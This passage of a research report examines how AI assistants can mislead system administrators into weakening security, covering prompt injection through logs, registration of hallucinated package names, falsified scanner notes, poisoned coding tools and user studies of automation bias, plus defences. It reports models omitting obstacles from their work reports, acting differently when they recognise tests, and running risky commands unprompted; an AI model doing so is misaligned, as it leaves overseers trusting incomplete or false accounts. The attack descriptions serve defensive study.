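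*An Empirical Analysis of HTTPS Configuration Security* (2021), a study of how websites set up encryption, raises another doubt by suggesting, as one possible explanation for its findings, that very few operators follow online recommendations exactly. They may instead adjust the settings until an online grading tool gives them a good mark, or use software that chooses the settings for them. The study also concludes that operators were moving to platforms that configured servers for them rather than getting better at it themselves.

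A forum gives its readers some protection that an assistant does not. Someone may have posted a warning below a harmful answer, and readers can compare that answer with others. Votes are less reliable, because people probably vote for an answer that solved their problem, and most never learn whether it weakened their system. Language models train on large amounts of public text, including such discussions, so they may learn the popular fix, the warning or both. Only testing the models can show which of these they give to administrators.

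### How often assistants get security wrong

In Shah's tests of false repairs in cloud logs, Llama 3.3 70B and Claude Opus 4.6 ran dangerous commands on harmless records far more often than the other six models, even with no attacker involved. A dangerous command doesn't always weaken security; it may instead delete data or interrupt a service. Ten harmless records are also too few to separate the best models from each other. Still, the tests show that the choice of model makes a large difference, and that a model that resists planted commands well, as Opus did, can still take risks on its own.

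The failure rate in the *Incident-Arena* tests is less informative about security because it also includes wrong diagnoses and incomplete repairs, which may not have affected security.

Liu and Gao's audits measure a different kind of advice, in which someone asks whether a piece of code is safe. DeepSeek Chat, which answered without the separate reasoning step, recognised only 45% of the flawed functions, so a person who relied on it would often use flawed code. DeepSeek Flash recognised 78%, but partly because it flagged most of the functions it was given, so its users would often reject code that was fine.

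These percentages come from a difficult test. The models saw each function without the rest of its program, which might have contained the missing safety check. The reasoning models ran at a low effort setting, because at the normal setting they often used up their allowance before reaching a verdict. Liu and Gao tested models from four Chinese companies, and the strongest models of late 2026 may do better. But an administrator who pastes a script into a chat and asks whether it is safe creates similar conditions, because the assistant does not see the system the script will run on.

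### Software that does not exist

Assistants also recommend software that does not exist. Administrators install much of their software as packages, ready-made components that a computer downloads by name from a public collection. A language model can produce a plausible name that matches no real package.

Recommending a package that does not exist is usually harmless, because the installation fails and the engineer looks for another component. But the installation no longer fails if somebody publishes a package under the invented name. An attacker can ask popular models for help with common tasks, collect the names of packages that do not exist, and register them. This is the software equivalent of "phantom squatting" on invented web addresses.

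Suppose the web shop's assistant makes up the name of a package for converting old payment records. The harm from this mistake depends on whether an attacker has registered the name. If nobody has registered it, the installation fails and the engineer loses a few minutes. If an attacker has, the installation succeeds, and the attacker's code runs on the shop's server with whatever permissions the engineer gave it. The package may also convert the records correctly, so the engineer has no reason to examine it.

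The attack depends on a model giving the same name to many people who ask the same question. That name will attract installations for as long as the model keeps recommending it, while a name produced only once is of little use to an attacker.

### Obstacles that the report leaves out

An assistant can also mislead an administrator by leaving something out. In November 2026, OpenAI released two models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. They scored about the same as an earlier model, GPT-6 Astra, on most of the company's alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. But OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that in two tests they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file.

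OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety report that accompanied the models, discusses this behaviour under the heading "Blocker Deception". The effect on the reader is the same whether or not the model omits the obstacle on purpose. OpenAI substantially reduced these omissions in Codex, its coding agent, by adding instructions. A company that builds its own operations agent on these models would have to write and test such instructions itself.

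The tests may also understate the problem. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, citing the system card, that Astra showed more signs of knowing when it was being evaluated. A model that recognises a test may report obstacles more carefully during the test than in real use.

When an assistant doesn't report an obstacle, an administrator can mistake an unfinished check for a clean result. Suppose the engineer closes the web shop's database again the next morning and asks the assistant whether any strangers connected to it overnight. The assistant cannot open one of the two connection logs, so it searches the other and reports only that it found no suspicious connections. The sentence is true, but the engineer takes it to cover the whole night's traffic and closes the incident. The engineer could have checked a false statement about a particular connection, but a report that omits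 the unread log gives them nothing to check.

The omission also adds to the one-sided feedback that favours weaker defences. A report that mentions no obstacles makes the task look complete, and the engineer would learn of the gap only if someone later checked the log.

### Assurances that the assistant does not check

Assistants often rely on other tools, such as scanners that look for security flaws, and these tools can be wrong. Liu and Gao tested whether models detect such errors. They wrote a program that examines code without running it and lists which safety checks are present or missing. They falsified some of the program's notes and gave models the notes with the code. False assurances listed a missing check as present in a flawed function and cited a line number for it. False alarms listed a check as missing from a fixed function that contained it. The models could have disproved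 either kind of note by reading the function.

Liu and Gao compared the results with those for true notes about the same operations. Five of the 11 models they tested show the range:

| Model | Change in share of flawed functions found, after a false assurance | Answers that disputed a false alarm | Answers that disputed a false assurance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | −19 points | 61% | 24% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | −14 points | 26% | 7% |
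| DeepSeek Chat | −11 points | 80% | 28% |
| Qwen Plus | −1 point | 36% | 45% |
| DeepSeek Flash | +4 points | 49% | 14% |

The results for Qwen Plus and DeepSeek Flash could be due to chance, as could the result for DeepSeek V4 Pro, which rests on only 29 functions. False alarms did not significantly reduce any model's accuracy. They sometimes improved it, because the model went to the flagged line, found the check and cleared the function.

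The models tended to stop searching when they read a false assurance. They often repeated it as fact, with phrases such as "the static analysis notes confirm", and moved on to another part of the code. They were misled mostly because they didn't check the claim. When Liu and Gao asked DeepSeek Chat in a separate step to verify each claim, it disproved 76% of the false assurances and 79% of the false alarms. However, it was less likely to catch every false assurance about a function than every false alarm, so assurances may also be somewhat harder to disprove.

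The size of the effect varied between samples. Qwen Plus seemed unaffected at first, but on a new set of functions its detection rate fell from 89% to 78% after false assurances. True notes raised accuracy by only about two points in the two models for which Liu and Gao measured this, so the tool's errors could hurt the models much more than its correct notes helped them.

Even without an attacker, a tool may give a false assurance because its analysis is faulty or its results are out of date. At the web shop, a scan from last month might show that the database accepts connections only from the shop's own servers. The engineer has since opened it to other connections, and asks the assistant whether the database is secure. The assistant reads the old scan and answers that it is. The scanner and the assistant now seem to be two sources that agree, but the assistant has only repeated the scanner's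 outdated result.

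## Why administrators follow misleading advice

Misleading advice weakens a system only if an administrator acts on it. The engineer at the web shop could have asked who else would be able to connect to the database, or chosen a slower repair. People in that position often follow the advice, and two fields of research help explain why. Fraud researchers study how one person persuades another, and human-factors researchers study how people work with machines that are usually right.

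### Levers of persuasion

In the 1980s the psychologist Robert Cialdini described principles that salespeople and fundraisers use to get people to agree. They include authority, liking, consistency and social proof (the tendency to do what others are doing). Frank Stajano, a computer security researcher, and Paul Wilson, who staged confidence tricks for British television, later drew up a similar list from scams. Their list includes distraction and time pressure.

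This research is about people deceiving other people. An AI assistant has some of the same means of influence by design and others by accident, and it gets the rest only if an attacker supplies them.

| Lever | How a fraudster uses it | Where an assistant gets it |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | Poses as a manager or technician | By design: the company chose the assistant and gave it access |
| Liking | Charms the victim | By design: developers train assistants to be friendly and helpful |
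| Urgency | Invents a deadline | By accident: the outage is urgent already, though an attacker can also cause one |
| Distraction | Keeps the victim busy with something else | By accident: the engineer is busy with the fault |
| Consistency | Gets a small agreement before asking for a large one | By accident: a repair has several steps, though an attacker can also plan the sequence |
| Social proof | Claims that everyone else has already agreed | Mostly from an attacker, or from colleagues in a shared channel |

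Authority probably matters most. A caller who claims to be from the IT department has to convince the staff, but the company itself has installed the assistant, connected it to the telemetry and told them to use it. Li and colleagues, reviewing earlier psychology research, add that fluent and confident behaviour makes a source credible, even when its suggestions are malicious. Developers want fluent answers but don't want wrong answers to sound as certain as right ones, so this part of the assistant's authority is accidental. An attacker can add to that authority, as with the made-up procedure number in Shah's tests.

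An outage puts an engineer under real time pressure, whereas a fraudster has to invent a deadline that the victim might check. An engineer watching the error count fall has little attention left to notice which machines can now connect to the database.

Assistants may also create time pressure even when there is no outage. For *Unanticipated Effects of Generative AI on Expertise Pathways and Performance Perception*, Abou Khamis, Assal and Matrawy (2026) interviewed 14 system administrators and other IT professionals who use generative AI every day. One said that some projects now took two weeks instead of two months. Managers come to regard this speed as normal but don't see the work of testing and correcting the assistant's answers, so an administrator who checks carefully can look slow.

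The influence of consistency is harder to identify. An engineer who has spent half an hour on an assistant's plan may be reluctant to reject the last step, because that would mean the time was wasted. This is plausible, but the engineer may instead trust the plan because it has worked so far. An attacker can exploit consistency more deliberately. The altered assistant that Wang and colleagues built got its user to accept a harmless-sounding suggestion before it gave the harmful answer.

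An engineer who consults an assistant alone encounters little social proof. That changes when the assistant posts a diagnosis in a shared channel and colleagues react with approval, or when text planted by an attacker describes a risky setting as common practice.

Some social pressures are weaker with an assistant than with a human. A help-desk worker who doubts a caller claiming to be the head of finance has to worry about offending a superior. An engineer can repeatedly ask an assistant for evidence without offending anyone, and can ask basic questions without embarrassment. Reciprocity, Cialdini's principle that people feel obliged to return a favour, also plays little part because the assistant asks for nothing on its own behalf.

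These differences should make an assistant easier to challenge than a person. However, an engineer who overrides the company's tool while customers cannot pay may still have to explain that decision to a manager the next morning.

### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to act on a machine's wrong advice or to miss what the machine leaves out. Acting on wrong advice is called an error of commission, as when the engineer opens the database because the assistant recommends it. If an engineer overlooks a break-in because the assistant's summary leaves it out, that is an error of omission.

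The idea that people rely too much on machines is much older than language models. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey of studies from aviation, medicine and the military. They attributed this over-reliance to people having limited attention and a machine that usually works well seeming to need little of it.

Relying on an AI assistant is often sensible. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians each answered 16 dermatology questions, first alone and then after seeing an assistant's answer with its sources. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, as they corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones.

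When the physicians were right and the assistant was wrong, they kept their own answer 64.6% of the time. They did so in 23 of 25 cases when none of the sources seemed to support the wrong advice, but in only eight of 23 when at least one did.

The numbers are small, and the physicians themselves judged whether a source supported the advice, so those already half convinced may have judged more generously. The result still matters for administrators because an operations agent typically supports its diagnosis with lines from a log. After a prompt injection, the log contains the attacker's line, so an engineer who checks the log will find the evidence where the assistant said it was.

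The physicians also had an advantage because they wrote down their own answer before seeing the assistant's. An engineer who asks the assistant first has no answer of their own to compare with the assistant's.

The closest evidence on errors of omission comes from programming. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people supervised a coding agent that wrote correct code for some tasks and introduced a defect in others. Some defects made the automatic checks fail, and others passed them. Participants readily identified the faulty code when a check failed, but they often missed the defects that passed the checks, while feeling highly confident. Some ran general checks that could not have revealed the defect, and some found evidence of it but misread it.

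A database that accepts connections from strangers is a silent defect in this sense, because the shop works and passes every check. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar and Passi, 2026) describes a similar habit among some of the 17 experienced developers interviewed, who treated test results as a guarantee that an agent's code was correct, even though tests cover only the behavior they check.

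In earlier interviews with 12 regular AI users, Dissanayake and colleagues also heard how this habit develops. One user checked an AI system's work at first but stopped after deciding it was doing a good job. Another became careful again only when an AI cited an article that did not exist, which the user said "snapped me out of it". An administrator who has left a database open may never get a similar warning.

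### Bad advice for a new laptop

Lit, Crowder and colleagues (2025), in *I know it's not right, but that's what it said to do*, tested whether a compromised chatbot can get people to weaken a computer's security. They told 15 participants that a new employer had sent them a Windows laptop to set up, with a security chatbot to help. The study's stated purpose was to try out the chatbot. None worked in cybersecurity, though four were software developers.

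Each participant completed five tasks on a simulated laptop, in an order that varied between participants: choosing a password, configuring the firewall, installing antivirus software, deciding whether to encrypt the drive, and setting the screen lock. For the first three, the chatbot ran on a model trained to give good advice. For the last two, the researchers secretly switched to a model they had trained to give bad advice with a justification, so different people got bad advice on different subjects.

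Lit and colleagues report in their introduction that eight participants followed all of the bad advice and four followed some of it. That would mean participants followed it in at least 20 of the 30 tasks, but the paper's discussion section gives the figure as 16. Even the lower figure is more than half of the tasks.

| Task | Bad advice | Trusted the chatbot | Distrusted it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antivirus | Run several antivirus programs at once | 4 | 2 |
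| Firewall | Open two network ports to anyone | 3 | 3 |
| Password | Use three or four characters, or a familiar name | 2 | 3 |
| Encryption | Leave the drive unencrypted | 1 | 4 |
| Screen lock | Turn it off, or set the longest delay | 1 | 5 |

Antivirus programs can interfere with each other when they run on the same computer. The advice to run more than one was persuasive because it sounded like common sense. A second program might catch malware that the first misses, and one participant called this "a smart move". Those who rejected the advice usually already knew that a computer should run only one.

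The firewall advice, by contrast, worked because most participants did not know what a port was for, so they had no belief for the advice to contradict. One wrote, "I have no experience with firewall configuration, so I followed the instructions". All three software developers who received this advice trusted it, and one followed it even though he thought only qualified network professionals should make such changes.

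Participants were much more suspicious of the advice about the screen lock. They did not need technical knowledge to imagine someone using an unlocked laptop. Lit and colleagues had expected participants to see through the password advice just as easily, but some accepted it. The chatbot told them that long passwords were outdated, and they may have taken this as another change in password rules, which already differ between websites.

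Distrust did not reliably protect people. Participants distrusted the chatbot in 17 tasks and trusted it in 11, yet followed its bad advice in 16. One who disliked AI opened the ports anyway. Another doubted the password advice, found its reasons poor, and still made a password from a person's name and a pet's. People therefore do not need to like the assistant to follow its advice, and authority can be enough when they do not know what else to do. One developer gave a middling trust score and explained, "I trust it because I was told to use it".

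Participants often judged the advice by whether the directions worked. One rejected advice to disable the screen lock but still gave the chatbot a higher trust score than before, apparently because it had correctly described where to find the setting. Another lost all trust in the chatbot after looking for the firewall settings in the wrong program. An administrator may make the same mistake when a command runs without an error, which shows that the assistant gave a valid command but not that running it was wise.

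The set-up made participants easier to deceive. They had no internet access, so they could not check the chatbot's claims. The instructions for each task also required them to base the result on the chatbot's advice, and people in a laboratory tend to follow instructions. Lit and colleagues reasonably argue that an employer who provides a chatbot creates a similar expectation. But real employees can search the web or ask a colleague, and unlike a work computer, the simulated laptop held nobody's data.

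### The HAT-Lab experiment

Li and colleagues tested many more people, recruiting 303 through Prolific, an online service for finding research participants. On the researchers' website, HAT-Lab, participants worked with AI agents that the researchers had compromised in nine scenarios, such as choosing a job candidate, answering email or comparing taxi prices. Each participant completed three scenarios without knowing that the study was about security.

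After each scenario, Li and colleagues asked participants whether they had noticed anything unusual. They counted "yes" and "unsure" as perceiving the attack, and an accurate description of what had happened as identifying it. They report that only 8.6% perceived the attacks and 2.7% identified them.

Both figures come from the group that saw only a general notice at the start. The two other groups saw stronger warnings and noticed more. The figures seem to count tasks rather than people, although the paper's abstract gives 8.6% as a share of participants. The results list 183 people in this group (the description of the method gives 101). With three tasks each, they completed 549 tasks, and 47 noticed attacks would be 8.6% of those. Across all three groups, 85 of the 303 participants (28%) noticed something at least once.

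Even so, most attacks went unnoticed, partly because some left little to see. In the taxi scenario, the agent added ten dollars to a competitor's fare, so a participant who did not look up the real fare saw an ordinary price comparison. The study therefore measures how rarely people detect deception from the agent's output, which is not quite the same as how gullible they are. An administrator who reads a plausible diagnosis has the same difficulty detecting deception from the output alone.

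Li and colleagues attribute the failures to six patterns of thinking, based largely on the participants' comments. They consider "task-focused tunneling" the fundamental one. A participant who missed the notice reported being "more focused on solving problems", a weakness that Stajano and Wilson call distraction. Another participant found the first few results correct and therefore trusted the rest. A teacher who used to check AI output two or three times decided that this agent "was just fine".

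Noticing an attack was most closely linked to two ratings participants gave for each task: how consistent the agent's output was with their expectations, and how much they trusted the agent. Those who found the output inconsistent perceived 24.3% of the attacks, compared with 6.9% for those who found it more consistent. Those with low trust perceived 23.2%, compared with 7.0% for those with higher trust. But participants gave both ratings after completing the task, so those who noticed something odd may have lowered their ratings because of it. What participants said about themselves beforehand was less useful for predicting whether they would notice an attack. Those who said they often checked AI output perceived 8.3% of the attacks, and those who said they checked it less often perceived 8.2%.

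### Whether experts are easier to deceive

In HAT-Lab, Li and colleagues claim that technical experts were sometimes more susceptible than other people, an effect they call the "Expert's Paradox". In their explanation, experts use their knowledge to judge the quality of the agent's work but do not ask whether someone has tampered with the agent. Good work then makes them trust the agent even more.

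The scenario closest to an administrator's work seems to support this. Participants asked an agent which software package to install. The agent had read a poisoned guide and recommended a malicious package with a name similar to a genuine one. IT professionals noticed none of these attacks, while other participants noticed 8.1%. In a scenario about assessing a job applicant's code, IT professionals noticed 9.1% and other participants 13.5%.

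There is only weak evidence that professionals generally notice fewer attacks than other people. In the group with only the general notice, professionals noticed 6.8% of the attacks and others 9.6%. Professionals also noticed a smaller share in the other two groups, but Li and colleagues report no significance test for any of these gaps. Their percentages imply that professionals noticed something in 44 of 357 tasks overall, and others in 84 of 552. If professionals and others were equally alert, chance would still produce a gap this large about one time in five.

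The groups may also have faced different attacks. Li and colleagues assigned the two coding scenarios and a medical one mainly to people with relevant backgrounds. If those attacks were harder to spot, that alone would make the professionals look worse. The label "expert" also probably reflects a type of job rather than a tested skill, because the study counts 119 domain professionals, exactly the number of participants who gave IT or technical work as their occupation.

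Participants with a master's degree or doctorate perceived 4.6% of the attacks, compared with 10.7% for those with less education, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. But an advanced degree does not necessarily involve knowledge of servers, and the more educated participants may also have received the harder scenarios. The results do not establish that expertise makes people easier to deceive, but they give administrators little reason to assume that a technical job protects them.

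### Security specialists with a poisoned tool

An older study, *Poisoned ChatGPT Finds Work for Idle Hands* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2023), tested 30 professional developers on work they knew well. They came from three software companies, and 12 of them worked mainly in cybersecurity. Ten used a tool that wrote code on request, ten used a tool that completed code as they typed, and ten had no AI tool. The researchers had poisoned the model behind both tools to suggest insecure code for the tasks in the experiment.

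| Flaw in the finished code | Tool that wrote code | Tool that completed code | No AI tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption key that never changes | 100% | 80% | 44% |
| Weak encryption method | 80% | 30% | 11% |
| Database query that an attacker can alter | 90% | 80% | 90% |
| System command that an attacker can alter | 70% | 50% | 20% |

The code-generation tool did the most damage. Developers who used it typically entered a short request, skimmed the result, and submitted the code after checking that it worked. Developers with the completion tool often first searched the web for an example and usually kept to what they found.

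The tool does not cause every mistake its users make. In the row on database queries, nine of the ten developers without AI also wrote an insecure query. Administrators also made many insecure repairs by hand in the tests by Shen and colleagues. An experiment that counts only how many people follow bad advice would overstate the effect of the advice, because it would include mistakes they would have made anyway.

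Security knowledge may have helped a little. Among the developers who used the tool that wrote code, five of the six without a security background accepted every insecure suggestion, compared with two of the four security specialists. The sample is far too small to be conclusive, but the difference is in the opposite direction from the Expert's Paradox.

Two of the specialists started with a safer choice and abandoned it when something stopped working. One was using the completion tool and had already chosen a secure encryption method when an unrelated error appeared. While he was fixing the error, the tool suggested the weak method, and he accepted it without question. The other tried to generate a random key, but ran into errors, ran short of time, and used the tool's fixed key. An administrator in an outage starts in the same position, with something that has stopped working and a tool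 that offers to fix it.

The experiment is from 2023 and used a small model, so its results are weak evidence of how often today's tools suggest insecure code. Its findings about how developers behave are probably less outdated. However, the developers were writing code for a test, not for customers, and people may be more careful when changing a live system.

### What security staff fear

Practitioners in security operations centres expect this problem. In interviews that Thurner and colleagues published in August 2026, the 25 participants rated five risks of using language models. Over-reliance received the highest rating in almost every interview, ahead of hallucinations and leaks of sensitive data. The researchers had listed over-reliance as a risk themselves, which may have raised its rating. A few practitioners also admitted that they did not always verify a model's output, which is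 stronger evidence because they had reason to hide it.

Most of them blamed people more than technology. They thought analysts with little expertise trust a model too easily, constant use weakens the habit of checking, and tired or hurried analysts accept its output as a shortcut. They also mentioned explanations that are logical but wrong. Analysts also feel less personally responsible for a decision they share with an AI system, they said, a cause that is not among the classic levers of persuasion.

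One manager described how people gradually stop checking a model's output. They use a model at home with good results, so they begin to use it at work. One day they skip a review because that is easier, and then they skip it again. Eventually the model makes more and more of the decisions, "and we are not even noticing it".

Several practitioners considered these tools most useful for junior staff, but some argued that only experts can reliably find the mistakes. Administrators interviewed by Abou Khamis et al. had a similar concern. One always assumed that the answer was wrong when the task was critical. Others worried about colleagues who lack the basic knowledge to tell a right answer from a wrong one, and some already saw this in interns.

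The problem could grow because administrators have traditionally learned to judge repairs by doing routine work and making mistakes, and assistants now do much of that work. An analyst in Thurner and colleagues' study predicted a generation that relies completely on language models, though the evidence for this so far consists of impressions. Experienced administrators' claims to be cautious also deserve some doubt, because the people in HAT-Lab who reported frequent checking noticed no more attacks than the rest.

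### From the laboratory to the outage

The percentages from these experiments can't be used to estimate how often working administrators follow bad advice, because an administrator knows what a port is and would reject a three-letter password. But no administrator knows every system equally well. An engineer who understands the web shop's code may know as little about the network rules of its database as Lit and colleagues' participants knew about firewalls.

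Administrators can also consult outside sources, such as the settings, the vendor's documentation or a colleague they can wake. This is the largest difference from the laptop experiment, and it should reduce mistakes. By how much depends on whether administrators think they need to check, and the participants who missed silent defects were often confident that they didn't need to. A web search can also lead to the same planted page that misled the assistant.

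Real stakes could make administrators either more or less careful than participants in a laboratory, who risk nothing. An administrator can lose customers' data and perhaps a job, which is a strong reason to be careful. During an outage, however, the business loses money every minute the administrator spends checking, so higher stakes may also make a fast repair more appealing.

The experiments also differ from real work in how often the assistant is wrong. In the laptop study, the chatbot gave deliberately bad advice in two of five tasks, and every scenario in HAT-Lab contained an attack. A company's assistant may give sound advice for months before it gives harmful advice. If people pay less attention to a machine the longer it works well, the experiments could overestimate how often an administrator would notice bad advice.

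Thurner and colleagues propose a closer test. Senior and junior analysts would sort alerts under time pressure, with and without a language model, while the researchers vary whether the model shows its reasoning, sources or confidence. To test administrators, researchers could replace the alerts with a broken service, have the assistant recommend a quick repair that also removes a protection, and record what each administrator checks before applying it.

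## Defences that need someone to notice the deception

Organisations teach staff to resist social engineering by verifying who is calling, looking for signs of fraud, confirming unusual requests through another channel and reading what they approve. These habits developed against human deceivers, and each relies on an assumption about the deceiver that may not hold for an AI assistant.

### Checking identity, and checking the claim

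Calling back can expose an impostor. The help desks that enrolled new devices for callers who claimed their phone was broken could have rung the number in the staff directory, and would probably have reached the real employee. Checking an email's sender works the same way. Both checks work only if the deceiver is pretending to be someone else.

An assistant that misleads an administrator is usually the company's genuine assistant, so the administrator can verify its identity without learning whether its advice is good.

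Identity checks remain useful when the assistant sends the administrator to somebody else. The administrator can compare a support number with the one in the vendor's contract, or a download site with the one in the vendor's documentation. These comparisons would have exposed the false airline numbers and the false OpenClaw installer.

In other cases, the engineer has to check the claim and find out where it came from. The claim that a restriction on the database caused the outage might rest on a measurement, on the model's guess, or on a line that a visitor typed into the order form. These sources deserve different amounts of trust, but the assistant's summary may present them all the same way. Developers can make the origin easier to trace. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes a system that divides its search for the cause of a fault into four stages and logs each one,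 which makes it possible to find the failed stage and restart from there. An engineer could use such a record to trace a diagnosis back to a line in the log, but would first need a reason to open it.

### Warning signs

Advice on phishing relies on the deception being visible in an odd sender, poor grammar or a slightly wrong web address. When the deception comes through an assistant, the only sign likely to remain is a suspicious link or phone number.

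The remaining signs are in the content. A diagnosis may not explain the errors, or a repair may require an unfamiliar software source. Almost anyone can notice bad spelling, but an engineer could notice these signs only with technical knowledge and some time to think.

The type of change the assistant recommends is a more practical sign. An engineer can decide in advance to check any recommendation to switch off a security control, widen access, restore older software, add an unfamiliar software source or silence an alert. This rule applies even when nothing about the assistant seems suspicious, and it covers honest mistakes as well as attacks. But it will lead to many unnecessary checks, because such changes are often the right repair.

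General scepticism helps only a little. In HAT-Lab, Li and colleagues' experiment with compromised agents, 37% of participants said they relied on their own judgment to question the agent's output. This group noticed 19.6% of the attacks, compared with 14.1% for all participants.

### An out-of-band check on the on-call case

An out-of-band check verifies a claim through a channel that whoever made the claim does not influence. A second phone line is often enough to check a human caller's claim, because the caller controls only the first line. To check an assistant's claim, the administrator needs a channel that neither the assistant nor anyone who can write to its sources can influence.

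In the on-call case, the assistant claimed that the shop could not reach its database, that the database refused connections from public networks, and that this refusal caused the outage. It also implied that the repair it recommended was acceptable. The engineer could check these statements against several sources.

| Source | What the engineer can learn from it | Independent of the assistant? |
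|---|---|---|
| The database's settings, opened directly | Whether the restriction exists | Yes, because visitors to the shop cannot change the settings |
| The cloud provider's history of changes | When the restriction began and who set it | Mostly, although some text fields may contain outsiders' words |
| The provider's documentation, at its known address | Which machines the new rule would admit | Yes |
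| The colleague who set up the database | How the shop normally connects to it | Yes, unless the colleague is repeating the assistant's diagnosis |
| A connection attempt from a machine unrelated to the shop | Whether outsiders can reach the database after the change | Yes |
| The error log that the assistant read | Which errors the shop recorded | No, because visitors can write to it |
| A page that the assistant cites | Whether the assistant reported the page correctly | No, because an attacker may have written the page |

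The history of changes is especially useful because it tests the claim about the cause. Suppose it shows that the database has refused public connections for two years. The shop worked throughout that time, so the restriction alone can't explain an outage that began tonight. Something else must have changed, perhaps the private connection the shop normally uses. If someone instead added the restriction ten minutes before the alarm, the diagnosis is much more likely to be right.

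An engineer who checks only the settings would confirm that the restriction exists and might therefore accept the whole diagnosis. Even if the diagnosis is correct, the recommended repair may be unsafe. In Samaddar's test, the diagnosis was right, but the fastest repair opened the database to any service on the same cloud. The engineer can address this second problem by checking the documentation and attempting a connection.

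The engineer also has to read these sources directly, because an assistant that an attacker has altered could misreport the history of changes. A web search for the error message may also return the same planted page that misled the assistant.

This check tests the claim itself, so the engineer doesn't need to know whether an attacker compromised the assistant, an attacker planted text for it to read, or the assistant made a mistake. However, someone has to decide to spend a few minutes on the check while customers cannot pay.

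### Why a second model is not enough

Asking another AI model is quicker, but if that model reads the same logs, it also reads the attacker's text. The two models may then agree only because the same text misled both.

Pasquini and colleagues showed that manipulated telemetry can steer operations agents into harmful repairs. If such an attack fools both models, the engineer will see no disagreement between them.

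Two models can also make the same mistake without an attacker. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a standard formula for the share of false claims that both models accept:

both accept = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

Here, p₁ and p₂ are the shares of false claims that each model accepts, and ρ is the correlation between their mistakes. Suppose one model accepts 10% of false claims and the other 5%. If their mistakes were independent (ρ = 0), 0.5% of false claims would get past both models. With a correlation of 0.36, about 2.9% would, nearly six times as many.

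Choosing models from different families did little to stop them accepting the same false claims in tests by Gorbett and colleagues. The tests covered 15 models on five sets of true and false statements, and judged each model by its written answers and by its internal activity. With one method of reading the internal activity, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another method, that share rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. The accuracy of the second model can therefore matter more than whether it comes from a different family.

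*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models' mistakes were substantially more correlated when the models were accurate or came from the same developer, so accurate models are not necessarily independent.

A second model can still catch ordinary mistakes. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts. Two fresh reviews by the model that had written the material found 42.7% of the errors. Replacing one of them with a review by a different model raised the figure to 56.7%. However, this was not significantly better than two reviews by the strongest of the other models, so the benefit may have come from a better reviewer rather than from combining two models. Song's reviewers were also not shown an attacker's explanation.

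Gorbett and colleagues propose a way to detect some mistakes without knowing the right answer. Someone asks each model about a claim and, separately, about its opposite. A model that accepts both must be wrong about one. But a model that accepts the false claim and rejects the true one is consistent, so the test misses its mistake. A persuasive false diagnosis in a log would probably cause this kind of mistake, because it gives the model a reason to accept the false explanation and reject the true one.

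A second model would be more useful if it were given different evidence, such as the database's settings and change history, without the logs or the first model's diagnosis. Any independence between the two models' diagnoses would then come mainly from the difference in evidence.

### Awareness training

Awareness training is based on the assumption that deception has recognisable signs and that people who learn them will apply them at work. In *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025) tested this in a randomised trial at UC San Diego Health. Over eight monthly campaigns in 2023, they sent simulated phishing emails to 19,789 employees, using ten different messages.

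The trial randomly assigned employees to five groups. Those in the control group who clicked a link saw only an error page. In the other four groups, a click led to a training page that was either static or interactive and gave either general advice or advice about the email containing the link.

Training lowered the average failure rate by only 1.7 percentage points, with trained employees 9.5% less likely to click in relative terms. The choice of message mattered far more. A notice about their Outlook password drew clicks from 1.8% of recipients, while a supposed change to the vacation policy drew clicks from 30.8%. Over the eight months, 56% of employees clicked at least once. Ho and colleagues found no significant relationship between clicking and how recently an employee had completed the compulsory annual security course.

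Employees completed only 24% of the training sessions, and more than half of the sessions ended within ten seconds. Employees who completed an interactive session were 19% less likely to click later than those who received interactive training but didn't complete it. The training may have worked, or careful people may be more likely to finish it.

Training employees to recognise phishing emails had only a small effect in a UC San Diego trial. It did prevent some clicks, so the title of the university's announcement, *Cybersecurity Training Programs Don't Prevent Employees from Falling for Phishing Scams*, overstates the result. An AI assistant's advice contains fewer of the signs that such courses teach, so there is little reason to expect training to work better against it. However, the trial did not test administrators, and a course could teach them a procedure, such as reading the history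 of changes, instead of a list of signs.

Li and colleagues suggest another kind of training, a "security flight simulator" in which people experience a safe attack. In the two HAT-Lab groups with the stronger warnings, over 90% of participants who noticed an attack said they would be more cautious in future, but the researchers did not retest them to see whether they were. The figure also excludes participants who noticed no attack, and they need the training most.

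Some indirect evidence suggests that earlier problems with AI help people notice attacks. Participants who reported such problems, or were unsure if they had had any, noticed 9.5% of the attacks, while those who reported none noticed 5.0%. But this difference may arise because people who look for problems are also more likely to remember them. Every HAT-Lab scenario contained an attack, so the experiment cannot show whether more cautious users would also reject good advice.

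A company could stage both false and sound diagnoses in a test system, then repeat the exercise months later to see whether its engineers had become better at telling them apart.

### Warnings during the work

A warning reaches the administrator at the moment of decision, but it is only useful if something can identify the doubtful advice and the administrator responds. HAT-Lab compared three kinds:

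| Warning | Share of attacks that participants noticed |
|---|---|
| A general notice at the start | 8.6% |
| A reminder beside every answer | 20.0% |
| An alert that interrupted the work when the output was suspicious | 25.0% |

Of the participants who received the general notice, only 24% noticed it. The interrupting alerts helped most when participants could easily check the output. In a web search task, detection rose from 9.8% with the general notice to 50% with the alerts, but in the taxi task, where participants had to check the fares, it rose only from 7.9% to 15%. The groups in these comparisons were small.

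Participants who saw the reminders and alerts but missed the attack often trusted the agent more afterwards. One IT professional said the alert "improved my overall sense of safety". People can take a warning as evidence that the system is well protected. An engineer at the web shop might similarly treat the absence of an alert as approval.

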